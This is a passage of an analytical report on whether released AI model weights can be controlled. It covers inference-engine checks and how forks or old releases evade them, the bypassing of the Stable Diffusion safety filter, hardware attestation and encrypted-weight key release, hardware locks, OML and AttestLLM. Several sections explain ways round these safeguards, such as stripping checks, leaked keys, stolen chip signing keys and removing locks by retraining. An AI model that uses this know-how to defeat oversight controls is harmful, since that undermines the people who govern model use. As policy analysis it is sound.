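The changed version should run the model just as well. The engine checks the weights before it starts calculating, so removing the check doesn't change the calculations or the answers. Removing a separate filter on prompts and answers doesn't change the calculations either, but the engine no longer blocks any text and needs less memory. Switching to a different program may also make little difference to performance. Mozilla AI compared llama.cpp, llamafile, LM Studio and Ollama on several kinds of computer and found that they performed similarly because they share code. Settings and build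 options mattered more, improving performance by up to 63 per cent.

That finding also gives people a reason unrelated to checks to leave the official version. A developer's blog post, *AMD-specific fork of llama.cpp* (devnull.land, 2026), describes a fork tuned for AMD graphics cards. On the developer's own card, it raised text generation from about 35 to 55 tokens a second and prompt reading from about 700 to 1,300. This is one person's result on one machine, but someone who installed such a fork for its speed would also escape a check if the fork's maker had left it out.

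Forks carry a risk that official versions largely avoid, because users have to trust a stranger's program. Someone who publishes an engine "without restrictions" could hide malware in it. That risk should deter cautious people and most companies, but a determined user can read the code and build the program themselves.

### Old releases

A check added to a new release of an inference engine does not affect earlier releases. The engine is a file on the user's disk, like the weights, and it can run without contacting its maintainers. If it can run a model today, it can run the same model on the same computer next year, as long as the user keeps both files and makes no other change that breaks the program. Even if the maintainers of every engine added a check on the same day, it would not affect people who didn't update.

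Old versions are also easy to find. The llama.cpp releases page offers ready-made programs for earlier versions as well as the latest one. If the maintainers deleted them, other copies would remain. The Linux distribution Debian stores an older release of llama.cpp in its own archive, and a public fork on GitHub still has instructions from March 2024. People who copy the project with Git, the system used to track changes to its code, normally get its full history too. Any of them could restore the version from the day before the check was added.

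Old releases become less useful as new models appear. Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026) reports that the version of 4 December 2026 added support for Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, Amazon's 1.1-trillion-parameter Ergo and several other models. A user still on version 1.0.0, released three weeks earlier, would have to update or find the code elsewhere to run them. The new version also fixed a fault that silently damaged some of the weights when users converted OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Old engines keep their faults, including security holes. These matter little on a laptop used offline, but a company would be reckless to run such an engine on a server that strangers can reach.

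A check is therefore harder to avoid if it is included in the first release that can run the model. Existing releases of vLLM already run GLM-5.2, so anyone who keeps one of them could avoid a check added now. If a future model had a new architecture, the maintainers could add support for it and the check in the same release. No official version would then run the model unchecked, and people who wanted to avoid the check would need a fork. This works only for new architectures, because old releases can run any model whose architecture they already support.

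### Keeping a fork up to date

Defenders of software checks can reply that a fork is harder to maintain than to publish. By November 2026 llama.cpp supported more than 150 model architecture variants, according to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026). NVIDIA, AMD, Qualcomm, Arm, IBM and Intel help it support their hardware, and the team automatically tests changes on a growing set of machines. A volunteer with a laptop could not reproduce this. If forks fell behind, people who wanted the newest models would have to return to the official version and its check.

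The reply is right about how much work an independent engine takes, but a fork that removes one check doesn't have to be independent. Its maintainer can take each new official release, with its new models and hardware support, and delete the check again. The AMD fork works much like this. It is a small set of changes to a particular version of llama.cpp, which its maintainer reapplies as new versions come out. The main recurring task is to adjust the changes when the upstream project has rewritten the code around them. Upstream maintainers could create extra work by moving the check in every release, but that would also take them some work each time.

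llama.cpp's own policies make this easier. Bevenius (2026), in *llama.cpp v1.0.0*, announced the first release under a firmer set of rules, and the team promised to change the leading version number whenever an update breaks compatibility with other programs. The team considers stability more important now that many applications depend on llama.cpp. A fork that kept the same interfaces could probably take the place of the official code inside one of those applications without much further change.

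The maintainers could counter this kind of fork by closing the source code of new versions. The fork would then have to add support for each new model and chip itself. The example of Valkey suggests that large companies will pay for such work when they depend on the software. Developers of released models would have an even more direct interest in supporting a fork. a16z notes that many AI labs and hardware companies already contribute code to vLLM so that their products work with it from the first day. If the official engine would not run a lab's model, the lab could send that code to a fork instead. But by closing the source to protect the check, the maintainers would lose these outside contributors and the users who chose the engine because it was open.

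AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, have also made independent engines easier to build. The devnull.land post reports an "explosion" in specialised engines by November 2026. Their makers typically focus on a few models or chips and have a leading AI model write all the code. One engine, Strata, can run a heavily quantised model with 180 billion parameters on a computer with a 16 GB graphics card and 16 GB of main memory. The post names only three such engines and gives no total count or estimate of the hours involved, so it shows that individuals can now produce working engines but not how much work this takes.

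It also describes a problem with Strata's results. Strata runs a mixture-of-experts model and, to save time, favours the parts of the network already in the graphics card's memory, even when the model would normally use others. This may make the answers worse, so a new engine built for speed can fail the fourth premise in a way that a simple fork does not. The developer who wrote the post preferred the AMD fork partly for this reason. They also tried a fork of vLLM for AMD cards but gave up because it was too laborious to build.

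Coding agents help the upstream projects too. The llama.cpp team told users it was bringing language models into its development work while keeping control of the design. If official engines improve faster, an independent fork takes more work to keep up to date, but a fork that only deletes a check inherits the improvements.

Supporting new models may also become easier for everyone. Hugging Face wants llama.cpp to draw on the model definitions in Transformers, its open-source library, and gihyo.jp reports that the long-term aim is to make adding a new model almost a one-click process. If that succeeds, independent forks could use the same definitions, and one of their largest maintenance tasks would take less work.

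Someone who wants to run a single blocked model needs only a program that supports one architecture and one type of chip, which is far simpler than a general engine. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, quotes Gerganov's original description of llama.cpp, which aimed to run one family of models on a MacBook, as "hacked in an evening". Gerganov is an exceptional programmer and had already written the underlying mathematical library, so others would have needed longer in 2023. The task is now much easier for a capable programmer, who can use a coding agent and copy from several complete open-source engines.

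### The Stable Diffusion filter

Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, provides a precedent. Stability AI released its weights in August 2022, and the accompanying software included a filter for finished pictures. A separate network converted each picture into a list of numbers describing its content, and the filter measured the cosine similarity between this list and stored lists representing unwanted concepts. If any similarity exceeded the limit for its concept, the software withheld the picture, and Hugging Face's version returned a black image instead.

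The developers published the stored lists without the words they represented. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out what the lists meant and found that all 17 main concepts were sexual. The filter ignored violence, and the researchers could also get sexual images past it.

Most people who wanted to avoid the filter could switch it off. Stability AI had presented it as a way to remove pictures that the user might not want, and said its settings were easy to adjust. AUTOMATIC1111, a volunteer project that became one of the most popular ways to use the model, left the filter off by default. Hugging Face's library kept it on by default, and developers who disabled it saw a warning advising them to keep it in services open to the public.

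Stability AI then tried to change the model itself. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it removed most sexual images from the training data. Users complained that the new model was worse at drawing people, and two weeks later the company released version 2.1 with looser filtering. Many hobbyists stayed with version 1.5. The company Runway, which had published that version, took down its download page in 2024, but other people's copies remained available.

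Casper and colleagues found that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. The missing filter only partly explains this, since people also fine-tuned the models to produce such images. Stable Diffusion is also a favorable example for critics of software checks, because its filter was optional from the start. A mandatory check would at least make users find another program. The episode better supports the claims that a popular alternative without the check will appear quickly and that withdrawing a model later does not remove it from use.

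### What defaults can achieve

A check that users can avoid may still affect the many who never try. There appear to be no published figures on how many people keep an inference engine's default settings or use only official versions. Such figures would be hard to collect for local software. llama.cpp, for example, advertises "no telemetry", meaning that it does not report back on how people use it, so its maintainers cannot count these users directly.

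Web search offers a rough comparison. In August 2024 a US federal court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The court noted that Google handled almost 90 per cent of US searches overall, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, received about 80 per cent of searches made in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. Some people who choose Edge probably like Microsoft's products, so the default does not explain the whole difference, but the court concluded that it had a strong effect.

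That figure probably overstates what a check in an inference engine would achieve. People who leave Bing as the default still get search results that are usually good enough, whereas someone whose engine refuses to run a model gets nothing and has an immediate reason to look for another program. People are most likely to stay with the default engine when it offers a good substitute. A person who wants help with a letter will accept whichever model is available, but someone who has read about a particular model and wants to try it may not.

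How much this helps depends on who causes the harm. People who carry out serious cyberattacks already spend time learning to use tools, so a default will barely slow them. But some of the people who make fake sexual images of a classmate or colleague act on impulse and have little technical skill, and even a half-hour obstacle might stop a few of them. A default could also prevent accidents, such as when someone downloads a model without knowing that its safeguards are gone.

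Companies have further reasons to keep an official version. Many control what employees can install, and their security staff prefer software that receives prompt fixes from a known source. To remove a check, an employee would normally have to change the company's copy of the code, which would leave a record of who made the change. The company could then hardly tell a court or regulator that it had run a blocked model by oversight. Large users such as Meta and Google, which a16z lists among those running vLLM, could easily maintain their own forks, but they also have the most to lose from being caught.

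But employees don't always follow company rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. Those were mostly hosted services that anyone can open in a browser. Installing a forked engine on a company computer takes more effort, but an employee can install one at home.

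Gomes also argues that restricting access to models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people to work where nobody can see what they are doing. This applies less directly to local engines, which already run models without cloud services' monitoring. A check could still leave users less secure by moving them from well-maintained software to forks that receive fewer security fixes.

The check's accuracy would largely determine how many people switched to a fork. If it blocked only a handful of dangerous models, most users would never encounter it and would have no reason to learn that forks existed. But at the error rate in the earlier example, it would wrongly flag about 29,000 unrelated models on Hugging Face. Each refusal would give someone with a legitimate purpose a reason to install a fork, and the fork would not check anything they downloaded afterward.

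## Hardware attestation and encrypted weights

Anyone can remove a check from an open-source inference engine, but hardware attestation can reveal the change, because editing even one line of vLLM would alter the statement that the chip signs. Attestation restricts people only if someone requests that statement and can withhold something when it is wrong or missing.

### How attestation works

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, divides attestation into three main roles. The attester is the machine that gives evidence about itself, the verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. For example, a hospital, as the relying party, might refuse to send patient records to a server until a verifier confirms that the server is running the official version of vLLM. The hospital could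 also run the verifier itself.

The evidence has to depend on something the server's owner cannot fake. Recent NVIDIA GPUs use a private signing key that NVIDIA fuses into each chip at the factory. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host computer. Certificates from the manufacturer identify the matching public keys, so a verifier can tell a genuine chip's signature from a forgery.

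The machine also has to record which software it starts. It does this by measuring each program, which means computing its hash. A small program in read-only memory measures the next program in the start-up sequence before handing over control, that program measures the operating system's kernel, and the sequence can continue up to the inference engine. Each program's hash comes from the one before it, so a modified program cannot misreport its own. Many machines combine the hashes in a special register, which software can add to but cannot overwrite until the machine restarts:

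new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ hash of the next program)

The symbol ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so changing any program in the sequence alters the final result.

A dishonest owner could run the official software, save the signed report and present it after switching to a fork. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The chip signs the nonce together with the measurements, so an old report contains the wrong nonce and fails. The verifier then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of approved firmware and software.

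A match shows that genuine hardware started the expected software, but that software may still have faults. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time step at start-up, so a report would not normally reveal that somebody exploited a bug later. The report identifies the model only if the weights are among the measured files or the measured software checks their hash before loading them.

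Knowing which software started is of little use if the machine's administrator can then read or change its memory. A trusted execution environment blocks that access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists its main properties: even the operating system kernel cannot read the protected memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and the hardware can produce a signed proof of the code it runs. The industry calls computing in such an environment "confidential computing". The environment often contains a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

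### Supported accelerators and the cost in speed

The H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and in the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations. The Blackwell products include the B200, the B300 and the RTX PRO 6000, a card for workstations and servers. Servers with B200s or B300s can protect up to eight GPUs working together, enough to hold a model as large as GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter.

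Support is less common outside these products. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) compared ten accelerators in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* and found trusted execution environments only in the H100 and H200. NVIDIA's earlier A100, AMD's MI300 and the chips they examined from Google, Cerebras, Groq, Qualcomm and Tesla had none. Their 2024 comparison does not cover newer products from those companies.

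The GPU also needs a main processor that can protect virtual machines. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies Intel processors with Trust Domain Extensions or AMD processors with Secure Encrypted Virtualization. The GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, which stops the owner from loading firmware that would misreport the chip's state.

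Servers need careful setup even when they have the right parts. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns that a configuration tested with one GPU generation, driver or firmware version may not work with another. Its sample configuration is a Dell server with two AMD processors, eight RTX PRO 6000 cards and about 1.5 TB of main memory.

Confidential computing slows inference only slightly. NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5, a released model with 397 billion parameters, on B300 GPUs with confidential computing switched on and off. It varied the number of simultaneous requests from 4 to 256 and used prompts of about 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. Switching on the protection reduced tokens generated per second by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, with an average of 3.9 per cent across the 14 tests. NVIDIA advertises "98% of performance", but only two of the tests reached that figure. Most of the slowdown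 comes from encrypting the traffic between the main processor and the GPU and from the extra delay each time the processor gives the GPU new work. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, there is relatively little traffic to encrypt.

### Key release on a customer's own machines

Suppose that a bank wants to run a proprietary model on its own servers. It does not want the developer to see its data, and the developer does not want the bank to copy the weights. NVIDIA has published a reference design for this situation, in which the developer delivers the weights encrypted and the bank's server receives the key only after attestation. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the process:

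1. The developer builds and signs a software image for a virtual machine, including the inference engine. It encrypts the weights and writes a policy that sets out which hardware and software may receive the key.
2. The bank's technical staff prepare the server, switch the GPUs to confidential mode and start the protected virtual machine from the developer's image.
3. The verifier sends a nonce. The virtual machine collects evidence from the main processor and the GPUs, along with its own measurements, and ties it all to the nonce.
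4. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values and the policy. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features and revoked certificates.
5. If everything matches, a key service sends the decryption key into the virtual machine through an encrypted channel.
6. The engine reads the weights inside protected memory and begins to accept requests from the bank's applications.

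NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the weights must stay encrypted outside the protected virtual machine, and that the system must "fail closed", meaning that any mismatch prevents the key from being released. The bank can still turn off or disconnect the server, but its administrators should not be able to read the weights.

This arrangement meets all four conditions for a control point. The bank has no readable copy of the weights, so it cannot bypass the key service. The key service can identify the model without comparing weights or answers, because the key opens only that model's files. It can refuse by withholding the key, and if the bank replaces the engine with a fork, the measurements no longer match.

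The protection does not cover bugs in the approved engine, a dishonest administrator of the key service, physical attacks on the hardware, or side channels, which are indirect signs of a computation, such as its timing. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists several of these limits. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken some trusted execution environments, and chipmakers have generally responded that their products are not designed to prevent such attacks.

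Physical access matters especially in this design because the customer keeps the server in its own building. A bank that has signed a contract and fears a lawsuit is unlikely to attack the server, but an intelligence service that obtained one through a front company might. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND, requires protection against physical attacks for models whose theft would be most dangerous. NVIDIA's design alone does not meet that requirement, so a developer would also need to control who could reach the machines.

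### Why attestation cannot restrict published weights

Key release works because the developer still has something that the customer needs. The argument about released weights turns on this point:

1. An attestation report is evidence and does not itself prevent a processor from running anything.
2. The report can restrict a user only if another party withholds something the user needs until a satisfactory report arrives.
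3. Running a model requires its weights, an inference engine and a processor.
4. Someone who has downloaded released weights can read them already, can install an engine without checks and can use a processor that demands no report.
5. That person therefore needs nothing from the verifier and can ignore it.

Z.ai could encrypt GLM-5.2 today, build an approved engine and set up a key service, but people would continue to use the files it published in June. Better hardware would not change this, because readable copies already exist. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar key-release scheme for machine-learning models, in which a manufacturer's service hands over "either the model or a key" after attestation, and the attacker may be the customer. Their example depends on the customer not already having the readable model.

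The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Someone might build a processor that withholds its computing power until it has checked that the model is approved. That would be a different control from attestation, and it would need a way to recognise the model. Or another party might withhold something other than the weights, such as its business as a customer or a licence to operate. That possibility makes attestation more useful against companies that host models than against people who run them privately.

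### If a key leaks

A leaked decryption key can turn a protected model into a released one. Anyone with both the key from step 5 and the encrypted files can decrypt the weights. The developer can encrypt future versions with a new key, but it cannot change the files people have already copied. Once somebody publishes the decrypted weights, users no longer need the key or the attestation report.

The developer could limit the damage from a leaked key by encrypting each customer's copy with a different key. A leaked key would then open only one customer's files and would point to the source of the leak. But the decrypted model would be the same for every customer, so one published copy would let others use it without a key.

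An attacker could also extract a chip's private signing key, use it to sign false reports claiming that an ordinary computer is an approved server, and then request the model's decryption keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore require the company providing the hardware to guarantee that the signing key has not leaked. If someone discovers the theft, the manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate so that verifiers can reject the chip, but this does not take back decryption keys the attacker has already received.

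### Models available only in encrypted form

A developer could let anyone download a model but encrypt its weights. The weights would not count as released in the sense used here, because nobody could run the model without a key. The developer could withdraw a faulty version, much as OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, by refusing to issue or renew keys for it.

OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, published a proposed open standard for this kind of control in September 2026. Its Weight Custody Manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the software and hardware allowed to decrypt them. Both the model's builder and the custodian, which runs the key service, sign the manifest. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE said it "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

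The process resembles NVIDIA's, with two details that matter for control. When a machine requests a key, its attestation report includes a temporary public key as well as the nonce and measurements. The key service encrypts the model key so that only the holder of the matching private key can open it, which stops an attacker from obtaining the model key by forwarding an approved machine's report. The permission also expires. Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the protected software must renew it at set intervals. If a renewal fails, the software must stop serving the model and erase the model key.

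OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and, separately, on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration instead runs the key service and the model's software in one ordinary program, with invented attestation evidence and a placeholder for the key. In Siddique's test, the service released the placeholder to the approved software and refused when the measurement changed. The standard's 91 automated checks also passed, but they use test certificates and leave out the cryptographic verification of GPUs. These results show that the rules work as written in the code, but not that a real machine would keep the weights secret or erase the key.

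The proposal assumes that the customer may control the server and all its ordinary software but cannot break the protected hardware. It also relies on careful review of the approved software. Siddique warns that if an approved program can export the weights, it can still do so after attestation. Pogorelec notes that a signature made with a chip's key is valid whether the key is used by an authorised party or a thief. Pogorelec also notes that OPAQUE refers to research on physical attacks but does not claim to have solved them.

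Encryption also removes most of the reasons people choose released weights. Users could not examine the weights, convert them to another precision or fine-tune them unless the approved software allowed it. They would also need supported hardware and a key service that stayed in business. A bank might accept these terms for a proprietary model that it could not otherwise run on its own servers, but someone who can download GLM-5.2 without conditions has little reason to accept them.

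In *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, Vinjam and Narukulla (2025) propose extending hardware-bound licences to personal computers, using trusted execution environments to tie each licensed copy of a model to one device. They present the idea as probably new, although RFC 9334 describes a similar scenario. The proposal would suit developers who want to sell models for local use, but it would not stop the same computer from running an unencrypted model.

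Encryption also protects only the weights, so a customer can still collect the model's answers and use them for distillation. The developer could build request limits into the approved software, but these would restrict paying customers.

### Proof from cloud hosts

A cloud host that runs GLM-5.2 has the unencrypted weights, so nobody can stop it by withholding a key. But customers could require attestation reports before giving the host their data and money, and a regulator with the necessary powers could require them before allowing it to operate. The host might have to show, for instance, that its servers run an engine that has a misuse filter and accepts only models on an allowlist. If the host deleted the filter, the measurement in its report would not match the expected one.

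Customers already have reasons to want proof of how hosts handle their data. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company Dragos found evidence of privacy failures at several hosts, some involving requests that specified no data retention. OpenRouter then removed 125 model endpoints from the list eligible for such requests. Kang objects that a promise not to keep data gives customers no evidence of what the host's software does with it.

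Some hosts also save money by substituting a cheaper model for the one a customer chose. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of hosted language models, including 50 proposed defences. It points out that customers who buy through a reseller need an additional mechanism to verify which model answers them. Customers could not adopt any of the reviewed cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider on their own. The provider has to install the equipment and supply the evidence, so customers need either enough bargaining power to insist on this or a law that requires it. None of the standards and regulations in the review covered this problem from the customer's side.

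The Canadian developer Cohere is moving in this direction voluntarily. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) describes a service that uses confidential computing to hide customers' data from Cohere and the cloud provider. Cohere plans to publish all the software that runs the models so that independent auditors can check that it does not record or leak data. Auditors need the software because a measurement is only a hash. Customers can use it to confirm that a server runs a particular program, but someone must inspect the program to find out what it does.

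Sharif's draft standard for model records would also link individual answers to a model. A host would attest to the model it had loaded and tie a signing key to that running copy, which would use the key to sign each answer. A customer could then detect an answer that came from anything other than that copy. As with the draft's records for quantised models, this would help only if the host took part.

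This kind of proof can restrict released weights only on machines the host presents for inspection. A host could attest honestly to 1,000 GPUs and run a forbidden model on another 100. To detect that, a regulator would need a reliable list of all the host's accelerators, or have to compare the host's purchases and electricity use with what it reports. If the rules applied only in certain countries, the regulator would also need to know where the machines were, which software attestation does not show.

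A company that sells access to GLM-5.2 chooses the inference engine, but one that rents out whole machines by the hour lets the customer choose. Confidential computing protects the customer's memory from the company's administrators, so it could make a forbidden model harder to find. The company could require customers to submit a report showing approved software before it gave them a GPU. It would then have to approve every engine and every update that customers wanted to use, including their own private programs. Many customers would probably prefer a competitor without this requirement.

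Even so, attestation could work well for large, law-abiding hosts. They have contracts and assets to lose, and they already buy accelerators that support it. Attestation would give a regulator better evidence than a written assurance, though it would reduce speed by a few per cent.

### Locking models to particular hardware

Clifford and colleagues looked for lower-overhead ways to tie a model to certain chips without relying on trusted execution environments or a key service. They assume an attacker who has the locked weights and knows the model's structure but lacks the authorised hardware. They designed soft locks, which make the model slow or inaccurate on other hardware, and hard locks, which make it useless there.

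Soft locks exploit differences between chips, such as the precision they handle efficiently. The developer fine-tunes the model to perform well in an authorised configuration and badly in an unauthorised one. The training minimises this quantity:

L(authorised) + λ(ε − L(unauthorised))²

L is the model's error, so the first term rewards good answers in the authorised configuration. The second term pushes the error in the other configuration towards ε, a high value that the developer chooses, and λ sets how much this term counts. In one test, a small image classifier was 91 per cent accurate at 16 bits but only about 30 per cent accurate after the researchers converted it to eight-bit whole numbers.

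Soft locks are an exception to the argument about published weights, because a developer could build one into weights that anyone can read. Users would have the model but could not run it efficiently. If GLM-5.2 had resisted quantisation, people would have needed about four times as much memory for its weights as they do at four bits. This would mainly have hindered people with modest hardware, whether or not they had harmful aims.

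The locks are not very strong, though. A user can simulate the authorised configuration on another chip. When Clifford and colleagues did this with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, the model ran at about half its normal speed. Retraining removed some locks after about five passes through the training data, while others left lasting damage. Adding random noise to the weights sometimes restored much of the accuracy. Their tests of the locks' strength used small image and text classifiers, so they do not show how a large language model would behave. As with safeguards, one person could remove the lock and publish the unlocked model.

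Hard locks resemble encryption, but the key comes from a physical property of the hardware. One version counts the clock cycles a GPU needs for a long series of additions. The count gives at most 20 bits of information, or about a million possible keys. For a small test model, trying a million keys would take between 4 and 33 days of processor time, depending on how the weights are scrambled. Larger models would take longer, but attackers could divide the work among many machines.

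For a publicly distributed model, the assumption that the attacker has no authorised hardware is a greater weakness. GPUs of the same type can share a fingerprint. In Clifford and colleagues' measurements, the RTX 3090, a gaming card, gave the same value as the professional RTX A6000. Anyone who owns a popular card could therefore unlock a model locked to that card, and could share the fingerprint or the unlocked weights.

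Another version derives its key from tiny manufacturing differences in a chip's memory, which can provide more than 256 bits, too many to guess, and identify a single device. But Clifford and colleagues note in a later poster that the method needs firmware support that is currently missing, and the developer would have to prepare a separate copy of the model for each buyer's chip. That would be closer to selling licences than to releasing weights. Clifford and colleagues state that none of their locks provides security on its own, and they recommend using them in addition to encryption and trusted execution environments.

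### OML and authorisation for each request

OML (open, monetisable and loyal) is a more ambitious proposal for models that anyone can download but can use only with the owner's permission. *Reclaiming “Open AI”* (Cheng, Contente et al., 2024) introduced it as an alternative to both openly released weights, which give their owner little control, and hosted services, which require users to trust the host. The idea began at Sentient, a start-up that combines AI with cryptocurrency technology. "Open" here means open access. Users would run a specially prepared model on their own machines, but each request would need an authorisation code from the owner.

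*OML* (Cheng, 2025) assumes a stronger attacker than Clifford and colleagues do. The attacker has complete access to the prepared model and as many valid authorisation codes as they are willing to buy, and may try to remove the authorisation check, change its result or forge a code. Cheng acknowledges that adding a check to the model's software fails because the user can find and delete it. The check has to be inseparable from the calculation that produces useful answers.

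Cheng considers three ways to achieve this:

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Rewrite the model and its code so that the check is hard to find | A skilled attacker can still take it apart |
| Trusted execution environment | Encrypt the weights and release the key only to protected hardware | Users need compatible hardware and must trust its maker |
| Homomorphic encryption | Calculate with encrypted weights, so that only the owner can decrypt the answer | Calculations take about 1,000 times as long |

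The second method is now practical. Cheng objected that GPUs with trusted execution environments were not yet commercially available, but NVIDIA had already introduced them with the H100. The method uses the key release that NVIDIA and OPAQUE describe, but also requires permission for each request. Homomorphic encryption would avoid the need to trust the hardware, but it would turn a ten-second wait for an answer into one of nearly three hours.

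Cheng shows that, in theory, an attacker who can make unlimited authorised requests can eventually reconstruct what the model does, no matter how the weights are protected. An owner would therefore have to limit the number of requests or make them expensive enough to discourage copying. The appropriate limit depends on how complex the model is and how accurate a copy the attacker needs.

OML 1.0, the version that works efficiently today, drops the requirement for advance permission. The owner trains secret pairs of questions and answers into the model before distributing it. If a company later offers the model without paying, the owner can ask the model the secret questions and recognise the answers. Cheng reports that 24,576 such pairs fitted into an eight-billion-parameter Llama model without a measurable loss of quality. The method could help an owner sue a business that sells the model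 publicly. It cannot stop anyone from running a copy, and Cheng concedes that private use would go undetected.

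## Chips that refuse unapproved models

People already have GLM-5.2's weights, so a hardware control would have to withhold computing power instead. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a forum post from August 2026, proposes GPUs that load a model's weights only if the model comes with a certificate showing that it met a safety standard. The author argues that released models are catching up with closed ones but lack the monitoring that companies can apply on their own servers. The author sees the GPU as a natural place for a check because even the most capable future models will need GPUs, mostly NVIDIA's.

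### A safety certificate for models

The post compares the idea with the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. A certificate authority, such as Let's Encrypt, issues a certificate to a site, and the visitor's browser checks it. Site owners get certificates because they want the public's attention, and the author thinks developers would get safety certificates because their models need GPUs.

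The comparison with web certificates is weak in two ways. First, a certificate mainly proves that its holder controls a particular web address, which a computer can check in seconds. It does not show that the site is honest, and many fraudulent sites have one. Second, the browser checks certificates for the visitor's benefit, and the visitor can usually click past a warning. A GPU would check models against the wishes of some of its owners, who would have a reason to defeat the check.

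The author doesn't settle who would issue the certificates or how the issuer would decide that a model is safe, which nobody can yet do reliably. The author suggests instead certifying that a model is unaltered. GPUs would run the version that the developer published, on the assumption that it has reasonable safeguards, and refuse modified versions. This would also block harmless fine-tuning, so the author considers applying the rule only to dangerously powerful models, such as those at or above ASL-3, one of the levels Anthropic uses to match safeguards to a model's capabilities. The GPU would then need some way to check how capable a model is before running it.

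It is also unclear where the check should go. The author favours CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs, because new GPUs tend to need recent versions, so their buyers could not avoid the check by installing an old one, as they could with an inference engine. However, CUDA's libraries run on the owner's main processor, where a determined user could alter them. Users could also bypass CUDA with an engine such as llama.cpp, which can use NVIDIA cards through Vulkan, a general graphics interface. A check in the GPU's firmware would be much harder to remove, because recent accelerators reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature.

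One proof of concept uses AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines, because CUDA's code is closed. That technology is part of the main processor, so the project does not show that a GPU could refuse a model. The project's developer considers NVIDIA's commercial incentives a bigger unanswered question than the engineering.

### How AttestLLM works

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a research system for small devices, comes closer to a working version. A different team from the one behind Stemma designed it for manufacturers that sell devices with a language model already installed, to stop resellers from replacing that model with an unauthorised one.

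A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces numbers called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. Before selling the device, the manufacturer hides a secret string of bits in the activations of every layer:

1. The manufacturer runs sample text through the model and records the largest activation in each layer. Layers with large activations tend to matter more to the model's quality, so they receive fewer bits. The average is 20 bits per layer.
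2. It chooses 64 secret trigger texts and saves the activations that enter each layer when the model reads them.
3. It makes small changes to each layer's weights, and to a secret matrix, until multiplying the layer's output by the matrix gives the right bits.
4. It quantises the model to four or eight bits per weight, then adjusts some weights again to repair any bits that the rounding has damaged.

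The third step minimises this quantity for each layer:

|P(output of the changed layer) − secret bits| + α‖changed weights − original weights‖²

P is the secret matrix. The first term is small when the layer produces the right bits, and the second is small when the layer's weights stay close to the originals. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

The device checks for these bits while the model runs. The usual trusted execution environment on Arm processors has only 10 to 32 MB of protected memory, far too little for a language model. AttestLLM therefore uses a protected virtual machine with 512 MB and examines a few layers at a time. After every 100 tokens, a timer inside the protected environment starts a check. The protected software picks some layers at random, copies in their weights, runs them on the saved activations for 16 of the trigger texts, and reads the bits.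 Because it has saved inputs for every layer, it can test any layer without running the earlier ones.

If any bit is wrong, the device resets and the model stops. A hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system, also monitors the memory that holds the weights. This should stop an attacker from presenting the approved model for inspection while running another. If the protected environment receives no response in time, the hypervisor halts the program.

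Zhang and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, with 1 to 15 billion parameters, on an Android 13 device with an eight-core Arm processor and 16 GB of memory. Every watermarked model passed. The same models without the watermark matched 56 to 81 per cent of the bits, but no layer matched completely, so the system would have blocked them all.

The checks increased the time per token by an average of 9.3 per cent for four-bit models and 8.3 per cent for eight-bit ones, while running the entire model inside the protected environment increased it by 473 and 626 per cent. The checks also raised energy use by about 7 per cent. The watermark had little effect on the models' quality.

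For the tampering tests, the researchers fine-tuned an eight-bit copy of Llama 3 8B on ToxicChat, a collection of conversations used to study toxic language. When they changed four of its 32 layers, those four failed the check and the other 28 passed. All 32 failed when they changed every layer, even though 85 per cent of the bits still matched.

Since each check covers only some layers, a small change can escape it. Suppose that an attacker has altered t of a model's N layers and that each check samples k of them. The probability of escaping r checks is:

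P = [C(N − t, k) / C(N, k)]ʳ

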